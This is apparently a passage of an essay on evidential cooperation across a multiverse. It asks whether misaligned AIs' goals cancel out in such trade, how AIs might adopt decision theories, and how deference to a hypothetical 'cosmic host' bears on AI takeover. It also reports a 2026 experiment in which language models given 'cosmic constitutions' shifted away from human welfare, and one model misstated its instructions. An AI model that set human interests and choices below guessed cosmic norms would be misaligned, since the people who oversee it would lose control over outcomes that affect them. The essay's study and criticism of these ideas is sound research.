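5. Trade therefore tends towards the values that social species usually evolve, with faint traces of everything else.

The commenter called this an empirical question, which a superintelligence could investigate by simulating many civilisations of people who feel nothing, so that nobody suffers. But the results would depend on which planets and laws of physics it simulated, and how often. Another commenter suspected that leaving out feelings would spoil the experiment, and that settling the question in general would require making a universe with different physical constants.

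Oesterheld accepts something like the first step. He writes that, on conventional views of the multiverse, almost everyone in it either evolved or descends from someone who did. The second step is less secure. Tit for tat works because others can return the favour, so an instinct for it needn't extend to creatures that can't. Oesterheld is reasonably confident only that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of *some* other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate. He also notes that holding grudges is useful only to animals that live in groups and have good memories. Social evolution may therefore spread vengefulness as widely as cooperativeness.

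### Evidence about what distant cooperators want

One way to learn about distant cooperators is to study people on Earth who reason superrationally. There are very few of them, so Oesterheld looks at groups that seem likely to accept this reasoning. In surveys, LessWrong members were about ten times as likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem as to take both. They were also overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than the average person in a Western country. Among philosophers, the choice of box hardly correlated with anything. The strongest correlation he reports is 0.15, with seeing one's own work as Wittgensteinian.

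He calls all this "very weak evidence" about the compromise, because it comes from a single planet and accidents of history may explain who took up the idea here. Early adopters are also often unusual. The typical computer user in 1970, for example, had little in common with the typical user today.

Cooperating superrationally doesn't show that someone is kind, either. Oesterheld imagines twenty pure sadists who play a game like Hofstadter's, except that the prizes are hours of torturing a slave. If they think alike, each should cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture.

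The other way is to study the processes that produce values. Cultural evolution might make superrationality most attractive to people whose values are unusual in their own civilisation, since they depend more on cooperation. It might also appeal to people who are curious about abstract ideas or already think of goals as utility functions. Some civilisations later destroy themselves and others may decide not to colonise space, so Oesterheld would give their values less weight than their numbers alone would justify. Some may copy their brains into computers or hand over control to AIs whose goals differ from their own. Even if we knew what a typical social species values, we wouldn't know the values of the agents who end up controlling most of the resources.

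In his piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Gloor makes a more modest proposal. He would include only value systems that we can observe on Earth, and weight them by the number and influence of adherents who are seriously interested in this kind of cooperation. He would then flatten the distribution to correct for historical accidents. For example, if one religion has a hundred times as many followers as another mainly because its early rulers won their wars, it should get much less than a hundred times the weight. Gloor thinks we don't need to guess at alien values, because our sticking to the values we know is evidence that aliens stick to the values they know, and everyone is better at serving values they understand. CLR's introduction to the subject adds that our best guess is that large parts of the multiverse resemble the part we can study.

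This is sensible advice for people who want to start cooperating, but it leaves everything unfamiliar out of the compromise, so it can't support the claim that a better-informed compromise would favour human values. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, says present-day humans would find it nearly impossible to work out the exact values of an alien civilisation. It offers, with some confidence, the broad guess that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer, but that is probably true of a paperclip maximiser too.

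### Whether the goals of misaligned AIs cancel out

In notes on the Slate Star Codex essay, Issa Rice reaches the opposite conclusion from the commenter. Rice writes that most civilisations may fail to give their superintelligences the right goals, in which case the universal law would reflect the goals those superintelligences ended up with rather than the goals that evolve naturally. The commenter also thinks that most superintelligences are misaligned, but the two disagree about whether the misaligned goals cancel out.

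Suppose there are 100 civilisations, each with one superintelligence that controls one region. Twenty of them share a goal, H, which stands for the values that social species tend to evolve. Each of the other 80 has its own goal, such as making paperclips or staples, and doesn't care about anyone else's. Each region can produce one unit of anything, and an extra unit is worth the same to those who want it no matter how many they have.

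If we sum utility across civilisations and weight each one equally, a unit of H is worth 20 and a unit of paperclips is worth 1. All 100 regions should then produce H, as the commenter predicts. But each of the other 80 civilisations would go from one unit of what it values to none, so they would stay out, as the participation constraint allows. No other deal is possible either, because each extra unit of one goal means one unit less of another. So 20 regions produce H, and the other 80 produce things that humans don't value.

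The 80 goals don't cancel out, because making staples doesn't destroy anyone's paperclips. Each goal would lose a vote because it has only one supporter, but nobody can make the agents who hold these goals take part in one.

Goals cancel out only if they are opposed. Suppose that 40 of the 80 want as many statues as possible, no matter where, and the other 40 want as few as possible. Each statue adds 40 to the sum and subtracts 40. The 40 that dislike statues don't want to build anything, so they lose nothing by letting H have their regions. H gets 60 regions, but the remaining 40 still hold statues, because those who want statues won't accept fewer than they could build alone. It's also hard to see why failed alignment would produce such pairs. A mistake at a factory might create an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but there is no obvious, equally common mistake that would create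 one that wants as few as possible.

Finally, suppose that alignment failures tend to go in one direction, as Bostrom thinks they might, and 60 of the 80 misaligned AIs share a goal, M. A unit of M is then worth 60, so everything goes to M under the same calculation that seemed to favour human values.

| Goals of the 80 misaligned AIs | What the equal-weight sum selects | What everyone would accept |
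|---|---|---|
| 80 separate goals | 100 regions for H | 20 for H, 1 for each other goal |
| 40 want statues, 40 want none | 100 regions for H | 60 for H, 40 for statues |
| 60 share M, 20 have separate goals | 100 regions for M | 60 for M, 20 for H, 1 for each other goal |

M would beat H with the support of only 21 of the 80 misaligned AIs, about a quarter of them. The optimistic argument therefore needs misaligned AIs to have very different values from one another, and one of its own premises gives some reason to doubt that they would. Rice suggests that failed AIs might have values that seemed good to program in but weren't the right ones. If social species have similar instincts, similar mistakes might seem good to them.

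In that case, M might at least resemble H. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom, and so replays one ideal experience forever. He thinks a future missing such details would contain almost nothing of worth. Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but not to that extent. To him, a world of repetitive happiness is boring but still far better than a world full of suffering, though he accepts that people with different values may disagree.

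The 60 AIs might also have goals that are worded the same but differ. Bostrom considers superintelligences that all have the preference "I want high reward". Each wants its *own* reward, so it gains nothing from another AI having the same preference. The 60 AIs would then have 60 separate goals, and an AI would have no reason to join the compromise if nobody outside its universe could affect its reward. If none of them joined, H would have 20 of the 40 remaining members, but it would still have no influence over the 60 regions outside the compromise.

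A further problem with counting members, which Rice mentions, is that entities that breed more get a larger share. An AI could give its goal a million times the weight by making a million copies of itself.

### What changes each party's share

No deal was possible with 80 separate goals because the example assumed that each extra unit is worth as much as the last and that all regions are equally good for every goal. Oesterheld describes a similar case: a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have a hundred tons of steel. He thinks such cases are rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous.

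Human values may do well in a compromise because they are comparatively easy to satisfy. Bostrom says we would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent whose utility grew in proportion to its galaxies would be indifferent. Suppose the first tenth of the land in every region provides 90% of what H could get there, while the 80 AIs still want as much land as possible. H can now give up nine-tenths of its own 20 regions, equivalent to 18 whole regions, in exchange for a tenth of each of the other 80, equivalent to 8.

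H then has a tenth of the land everywhere. If a full region is worth 1 to H and a tenth of a region is worth 0.9, its total rises from 20 to 100 × 0.9 = 90. The 80 AIs together have 90 regions' worth of land instead of 80, so each gains 12.5%. Human values would have achieved 90% of what was possible, even though they would seem to have lost badly on a map of this cosmos.

Whether H gains from the deal depends on the way in which it is easy to satisfy. If it needed only ten regions in total, its own 20 would be enough, and it would gain nothing. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* therefore bases its case for large gains partly on returns that diminish within the part of the universe an agent can affect, but not across different parts. People who want as much happiness as possible don't have diminishing returns, because another happy galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, so they would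 be in the same position as the paperclip maximisers.

Comparative advantage can help even agents whose goals are never satisfied, as it helped the two farmers. Suppose H's 20 regions can each produce either 1 unit of H or 3 units of anything else, while 20 of the other regions can each produce either 3 units of H or 1 unit of their owner's goal. If these two groups of civilisations work for each other, H rises from 20 units to 60, and each of the 20 other goals rises from 1 to 3. But the agents who already hold a goal could also have the advantage in pursuing it, since they know it best. Oesterheld points out that if the queen and king each became more efficient with practice, they should both stick to their own product. He doesn't think this applies to us at present, because the things people acquire while pursuing their goals, such as money and political influence, are useful for almost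 any goal.

Each share also depends on how much agents care about distant regions. In the deal over land, each civilisation that holds H gives up a tenth of the value of its own region, and still gains if it cares about a distant region at least 1/700 as much as its own. An AI gives up a tenth of its region and gets a little under a quarter of a region's worth of land elsewhere, so it gains only if it cares about distant land at least 44% as much. AIs that care mostly about their surroundings would refuse these terms, and H would get nothing in their regions.

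People may also want different things for distant places than they want at home. Bain and colleagues (2013), cited by Oesterheld, asked people to picture society in 2050 after various changes, such as success against climate change or the legalisation of cannabis. Only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether they supported it today. Expectations about crime, poverty and economic development mattered less, or only in some contexts.

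If people feel the same way about other universes, humanity may bring more concern for virtue and less for happiness to the compromise than a utilitarian would expect. Oesterheld treats the result as an illustration rather than a guide to action. The people in the study may have cared about kindness mainly because it makes others better off, and they weren't thinking about aliens. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would also disagree about what a caring and moral society looks like.

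### Your own values as one sample among many

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* uses a model to show how small a part your own values might play in what you do. There are a million agents, and 1% of them share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or hand out $3, divided equally among all the agents' values. If you hand out the $3, your own values get 3 cents.

Cooperating can still be the better choice. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* assumes that your choice makes agents who share your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and other agents 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar then earns your values about $21 in expectation, while cooperating earns them about $30, almost all of it from agents with other values. But if your influence on those agents were half as strong, cooperating would earn about $15, and taking the dollar would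 be better.

Your values are also evidence about what others want, but fairly weak evidence. Suppose you survey 1,000 people and find that ten share your values. Adding yourself to the sample raises the share from 1% to 1.1%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum concludes that our own values should guide our actions only to a very minor degree. This seems right about the weight they get, unless the agents correlated with you are unusually likely to share them. But you could still be right to spend more than a small fraction of your time on your own values, because you may be much better at serving them than anyone else's.

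Local attachments tend to lose out in a compromise even if everyone has them. Suppose each of 100 civilisations can use its region either to build monuments to its own history or to improve the lives of whoever lives there. Each values its own monuments at 0.6 and a region of better lives, wherever it is, at 0.4. If each acts alone, it builds monuments and gets 0.6. If they all improve lives instead, each gets 100 × 0.4 = 40, so they would all agree to give up the monuments. Oesterheld makes this argument in general terms but adds that it has limits. Some attachments may be very strong up to a point, as most people care mainly about their own well-being until they have enough of it. And agents that care *only* about their own monuments would lose by joining.

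Some local attachments cancel out. Many people on Earth like Marxism, Islam or the United States, and many others dislike them, so Oesterheld finds it unclear whether the compromise would count any of these as good. He also draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that American conservatives respect the authorities of their own tribe, not authority in general, and would be happy to see Iranians protest against theirs. A distant cooperator can't do much for such values unless it lives under the right authorities. Exceptions include the wish that children everywhere obey their parents and the wish that nature on other planets stay untouched. Outsiders may also want to preserve traditions in general, but this wish is usually weak, and few people would keep human sacrifice going for the sake of tradition.

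Values that focus on suffering are in a better position, because they concern any creature that can suffer, wherever it lives. The same Effective Altruism Forum commenter read widely about moral philosophies and found none that opposed reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution. The commenter tentatively guessed that the most cooperative thing is to reduce suffering where this doesn't involve complicated trade-offs.

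But people who focus on suffering disagree with others about many of the trade-offs. They may oppose settling a new planet because some of its inhabitants will suffer, while others want the happiness, art and knowledge that the rest will produce. Oesterheld, who himself gives strong priority to preventing suffering, advises against trying to shift people's concern from such things to suffering. Doing this in a civilisation with average concern for suffering is evidence that agents elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are trying to shift concern the other way. The two efforts offset each other, and both sides could have spent the resources on something they agreed about.

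He makes an exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average among cooperators, where it may help if everyone pulls towards the average. Someone who thinks that humanity neglects suffering and someone who thinks that it neglects beauty can claim this exception with equally little evidence, because both have to compare humanity with civilisations they know nothing about.

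## What convergence would mean for the goals given to AI

If every capable agent ends up serving the same compromise, the goal an AI starts with might seem to matter little. An AI built to care about people and one that wants only paperclips would both work out what the compromise requires and do it. AI companies could stop trying to give their AIs the right goals and just wait for them to become clever enough to work out the compromise.

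Even if many agents cooperate across the multiverse, a very intelligent AI could, if the orthogonality thesis is right, have a goal that gives it no reason to join them, such as a high number on its own reward counter or paperclips only on Earth. Builders who want their AI to cooperate therefore have to give it a goal that provides a reason to.

Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might let an AI that does join use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. If an AI controls a billion galaxies and may do as it likes with 1% of them, the goal it started with determines what happens in ten million galaxies, which may include ours. A paperclip maximiser could follow the compromise everywhere else and use its allowance to turn the Earth into paperclips.

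Bostrom considers another argument for indifference. Suppose superintelligences built by humanlike civilisations make up the whole cosmic host (whoever dominates at the largest scale), and every goal we might give our AI is already common among them. Whichever goal we choose, we add one more AI from the same distribution as the rest, which might seem fair to the existing members. Bostrom thinks this inference is on "very shaky ground", partly because the host may have members of quite different origins and want an AI that represents them too. Even if the inference worked, it would show only that the host has no complaint, and humans could still lose everything they care about here.

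By ECL's reasoning, neglecting an AI's goals is evidence that similar civilisations neglect them too. Suppose a civilisation that tries hard has a 50% chance of building an AI with the goals it intended, and one that doesn't try has a 10% chance. If a thousand civilisations reason alike and none of them tries, about 100 will end up with AIs that share their makers' values, instead of about 500. The compromise that was supposed to make our AI's goals unimportant would then reflect much less of what evolved species want.

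Finnveden asks in *Implications of ECL* how much ECL should reduce our concern about AI takeover. If our decisions are correlated with those of distant misaligned AIs, then a misaligned AI here getting what it wants would be slightly good, other things being equal, because many distant cooperators might want it too. He thinks this is unlikely to reduce the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. He also doubts the correlation is strong, because AIs probably have minds less like ours than evolved aliens do, and face different decisions.

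### Whether an AI would adopt the reasoning by itself

To cooperate across the multiverse, an AI must have a goal that covers distant places and be willing to act on correlations it doesn't cause. Even a very intelligent AI might not correct a bad decision theory, because it would judge the correction by the theory it already has.

Suppose an AI uses causal decision theory and can rewrite its own code on Monday. On Friday it will face Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor. Each time, there is $1,000 on the table and a closed box that holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the AI would leave the $1,000. One predictor will scan the AI's code on Wednesday. The other scanned it on Sunday, before the AI could rewrite it.

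If the AI rewrites itself to leave the $1,000 when it faces the Wednesday predictor, it causes that predictor to fill the box and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But nothing it does on Monday can change what the Sunday predictor saw, so by its own standards it should program itself to take both the $1,000 and the closed box in that case. It will probably find the closed box empty. The new code acts on some correlations and ignores the rest. Agents in other universes never scan the code, so the AI has no more reason to act on its correlation with them than on its correlation with the Sunday predictor. This illustrates Yudkowsky's suggestion that such an AI would never become updateless.

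Perhaps losing money would push the AI further. Nguyen and Aldred describe a case by Oesterheld and Conitzer in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections to ECL with replies. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who follows causal decision theory thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, and so buys it. The buyer loses 25 cents on average, because the chosen box holds $3 only a quarter of the time. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, the buyer foresees the loss and pays, despite having the option to refuse the offer and buy nothing.

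An AI that noticed this weakness would want to fix it. But Nguyen and Aldred add that some versions of causal decision theory, in which agents make a plan and stick to it, aren't exploitable in this way. An AI could therefore stop paying the fee without caring about correlations with agents in other universes.

A causal reasoner with some doubts about causal decision theory might still cooperate. MacAskill and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Aldred cite, argue that an agent unsure which decision theory is right should give more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. Suppose an AI gives evidential decision theory a 1% chance of being right, and cooperating loses 1 unit but gains 10,000 if that theory is right. The expected gain of 100 units outweighs the loss, so the AI cooperates. An AI certain of causal decision theory would not, and training might produce either kind of AI. Nguyen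 points out that people don't all reason causally, even though, as far as she understands it, evolution should in the limit favour causal reasoning. It seems unwise to be confident about what AIs will do when we know so little about how even humans came to reason as they do.

Critch is among the more hopeful writers about shared norms, but he doesn't expect them to protect us from our own AI. In *Acausal normalcy* he says that acausal norms are not so compelling that AI would automatically discover and obey them. Humans don't automatically follow them either. He also says that they don't solve existential safety, the problem of keeping humanity from being destroyed. When a commenter argued that we are too unprepared for such norms to matter yet, Critch agreed and added that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

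An AI could ignore the norms without failing by its own standards if it had a local goal or used causal decision theory.

### Loading the compromise or letting the AI find it

If AIs won't reliably join the compromise on their own, people could try to build ones that will. Oesterheld writes that builders could either give the AI the compromise values directly or build one that discovers superrational cooperation by itself.

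To give an AI the compromise values directly, its builders would need to know which agents are part of the compromise and how much weight each one gets, and nobody knows this. The AI would also keep those values even if the argument for ECL turned out to be mistaken, whereas an AI that kept human values and cooperated only because it found the argument convincing could stop cooperating.

DiGiovanni raises a similar worry about his own values in a comment on Nguyen and Aldred's list. He writes that he would be very wary of changing his values irreversibly because of such a complicated philosophical argument. An ideal agent could change its values on condition that they change back if the argument fails, but he isn't an ideal agent. It is doubtful that anyone could build this condition into an AI and trust it to work.

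The obvious way to pursue Oesterheld's second option is to give the AI a decision theory that recommends cooperation. Wei Dai, who asked in 2009 whether all reflective agents would adopt one set of preferences, now advises against this. He says decision theory has so many open problems that we are unlikely to solve it in time to trust an AI with a theory that humans specified. He would rather make the AI philosophically competent and let it solve decision theory before it decides anything as important as whether to do ECL.

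Nguyen agrees with much of this. She thinks researchers should try to prevent "silly path-dependencies", in which an AI ends up with a decision theory because of an accident of training. They could test how an AI's views on decision theory change under different conditions, and whether it gets better at decision theory as fast as it gets better at other things. She is willing to nudge an AI on a few points, such as what to do in a particular decision problem, but doesn't claim to know which complete theory is right. She also isn't excited about any of the existing ideas for intervening.

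The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because an AI's philosophical competence also has to come from its training. If two competent AIs can start from different assumptions and settle on different decision theories, Dai's proposal leaves the choice of decision theory to training too.

### Whether anyone has to act early

Nguyen and Aldred argue that people may now be able to influence whether AIs do ECL, but may not be able to later. Humans might build a misaligned AI that no longer listens to them. They might build an AI that does what its operators want, and those operators might not want it to think about ECL. Or they might give an AI the right values but fail to protect it from serious errors when it starts reasoning about such unfamiliar questions.

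They say that this case is most plausible if views on decision theory don't converge, so that the conclusions future people and AIs reach depend on what we do this decade. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ECL would lead all rational agents to one morality. If good reasoning leads every agent to ECL, an AI that reasons well will reach it without our help. If it doesn't, early work could matter a great deal, but many capable agents elsewhere will never join.

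Nguyen also wonders whether some trades have to begin before anyone knows how their own AI will turn out. Suppose two distant civilisations each have an independent 50% chance of building an AI with the intended values, and the first tenth of a region provides 90% of the value a civilisation could get from the whole region. If neither helps the other, each can expect 0.5 of a region's full value. Suppose instead that both follow a policy of giving a tenth of their region to the other's values if they succeed and the other fails. The giver loses about 1% of its region's value, and the receiver gets 90% of a region's value instead of nothing. Each can then expect about 0.72.

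Once a civilisation knows it has succeeded, though, a partner who failed can do nothing in return. Nguyen isn't sure whether people must commit to such a policy now, or whether an updateless AI would later see that it was the right policy and carry it out anyway.

A similar difficulty is that an AI that learns too much about other agents may lose its reason to cooperate with them. Nguyen suggests making AIs aware of this early, so that they don't accidentally weaken their correlations with other agents. Finnveden, however, suggests that it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent, which would make it hard for them to protect those correlations deliberately.

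Early work might also reduce the chance of getting alignment right. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in emails that Nguyen and Aldred quote, guessed that building an AI that follows ECL's recommendations might be 20% as good as building an aligned one. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a project makes a misaligned AI 10 percentage points more likely to follow those recommendations. The project is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 of an aligned AI. Lowering the chance of alignment by one percentage point would roughly cancel that gain. Christiano later said that 20% seemed too low, but the estimate would have to be much higher to justify neglecting alignment.

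### Cooperativeness instead of the right goal

Bostrom wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen", and compares this to parents raising a child to respect the community's norms. A good citizen contributes to the lives of those around it and can have interests of its own, but doesn't push them too hard. The proposal doesn't require a list of the compromise values or a finished decision theory.

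Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI's goals are than about how cooperative it is. How cooperative it is may depend on its decision theory and on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning that they can mostly be achieved with modest resources. He also suggests that making a superintelligence's goals highly satiable may be technically easier than fully aligning it with what humans want.

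Satiable goals could help humans as well as the host. Suppose an AI can have one galaxy for certain by cooperating, or try to seize a thousand galaxies with a 10% chance of success and get nothing if it fails. If its utility grows in proportion to its galaxies, trying to seize them is worth 100 and cooperating is worth 1. If one galaxy gives it everything it wants, cooperating is still worth 1 but trying to seize more is worth only 0.1. Humans would be much safer with an AI that had the second kind of goal, even if it wanted only paperclips, provided they could offer it the galaxy.

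But the host's interests don't always favour alignment. If alignment failures usually produce AIs with resource-hungry goals that compete with one another, Bostrom thinks the host may want us to solve alignment. If nearly all failures produce the *same* resource-hungry goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs with that goal, it may want us to fail, because our failure would add another such AI.

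Finnveden concentrates on AIs that turn out misaligned anyway, in several posts including *ECL with AI* (dated August 2023 on the EA Forum). *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* considers ways to make a misaligned AI treat distant civilisations better. One is to avoid giving it values that make it spiteful or unwilling to compromise. Finnveden estimates that ECL could make such work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The estimate doesn't show how this work compares with alignment work, since ten times a small value may still be small.

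He is more doubtful about shaping a misaligned AI's final goals so that distant misaligned AIs would like them, because it seems very hard to know which changes would help. Removing spite is safer, since almost everyone who meets a spiteful AI is worse off. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests that humans might benefit too. If misaligned AIs have escaped control but humanity still has a reasonable chance of winning, a willingness to make deals could leave both sides better off than a war would.

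### Deferring to norms that nobody knows

Respecting the norms of a host is riskier than being cooperative in general, because nobody knows what the norms are. An AI might guess wrong, or guess right and find that the norms are bad for us. Bostrom argues that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be arrogant, but an AI willing to give way to unknown norms gives humans no guarantee that it will protect even their most basic interests.

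He does offer the host a safeguard. An AI aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, so building it could do the host only limited harm. This doesn't protect humans, because an AI that concluded the host wanted to use the Earth for something else would have no reason to shut down. People would also find it hard to prove the AI wrong about beings they have never observed.

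Critch thinks the norms at least wouldn't require a species to give up its own survival. He argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they wouldn't have agreed to rules against their own existence. This is some comfort if weak species have a say in the rules, but if only strong species do, they could protect their own existence without protecting ours.

The timing of AI development could bring the same conflict much sooner. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that nobody on Earth ever builds superintelligence. A leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety mechanisms would concern the host less than a global moratorium, which might become permanent. Humans have to live with the result, and may have good reasons to choose the longer delay. If an AI or its makers let a guess about the host settle the matter,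 people could lose that choice because of beings who may not exist.

### Language models with cosmic constitutions

In March 2026, an experimenter on LessWrong tested whether current AI models would favour cosmic norms if instructed to. The experimenter used language models to write 30 short scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, a model had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering, and following the cosmic host's preferences. The models answered first with no special instructions and then with a constitution (a document setting out an AI's values) in the prompt. One constitution was for an AI that is 90% confident in the cosmic host. Most models answered each scenario three times under each condition.

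Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the cosmic answer 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% with this one. With a constitution for an AI that is only 10% confident in the host, its cosmic answers fell by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points under the 90% constitution. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, moved 18 points away from human welfare, but nearly all of that shift was toward reducing suffering.

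The experimenter also wrote a constitution with no mention of aliens, simulations or a cosmic host. It relied mainly on updateless reasoning, in which an agent chooses the policy it would want all similar agents to follow and keeps its commitments. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's cosmic answers rose by 25 points under this constitution, more than under the cosmic one. Those of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rose by 26 points, compared with 12 under the cosmic one. So the word "cosmic" can't explain the whole effect, and the experimenter suspects that Gemini was following the decision theory.

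But the stripped constitution also left out the language about human welfare and the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. The experimenter found that at least four of the thirty scenarios were especially sensitive to that rule. Four scenarios make up 13 points, and the gap between the two constitutions was 8 points for the older Gemini model and 14 for the newer one, so removing the suffering rule could account for nearly all of the gap.

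In one of these scenarios, "Empathy Engine", trillions of simulated beings suffer inside a machine. Without a constitution, several models chose the cosmic answer and kept the machine running. The 90% constitution made them less likely to do so, because they applied its rule about suffering. One version of the open model Qwen3 argued that agents who tolerate such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. Another version, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, kept the machine on despite having the same instructions about cosmic cooperation.

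On separate questions about Newcomb's problem, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro Preview towards evidential decision theory by 29 points and Opus 4.5 by 12. Opus 4.5's cosmic answers in the scenarios had risen by only 4 points. A model's answers can evidently move towards the reasoning behind ECL without giving much more weight to what a cosmic host might want.

The samples are small. Three runs of 30 scenarios make 90 answers. If these were all independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about 6 points, and a rise of 17 points would be hard to attribute to luck. But a model tends to answer the same scenario the same way each time. If the second and third runs add little information beyond the first, the typical chance variation is about 11 points, and a 17-point rise is much weaker evidence of a real effect. A shift of 3 points would mean little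 in either case.

More runs wouldn't show what a model would do with real power. The experimenter gave the models a role in a prompt, and training a model on the same document might have quite different effects. Language models also wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions, so the results may partly reflect how one model responds to science fiction written by another. The experimenter suggests repeating the test with a constitution of similar length and structure but scrambled reasoning. If Gemini's answers changed as much as they did with the original, the original's reasoning probably didn't cause the change.

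In a panel discussion among three models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the constitution that put the cosmic host at about 10%, but described it as closer to 90%. The other two models quoted the text back to it. In one of the two runs, it never corrected itself and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The experimenter had not been able to reproduce this by 25 March and says a fault in the code may have caused it. Google had retired the model on 9 March, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer ones since. The effect of the cosmic constitution fell from 17 points to 12 between Gemini 3 and 3.1 alone, so the March figures may not apply to current models.
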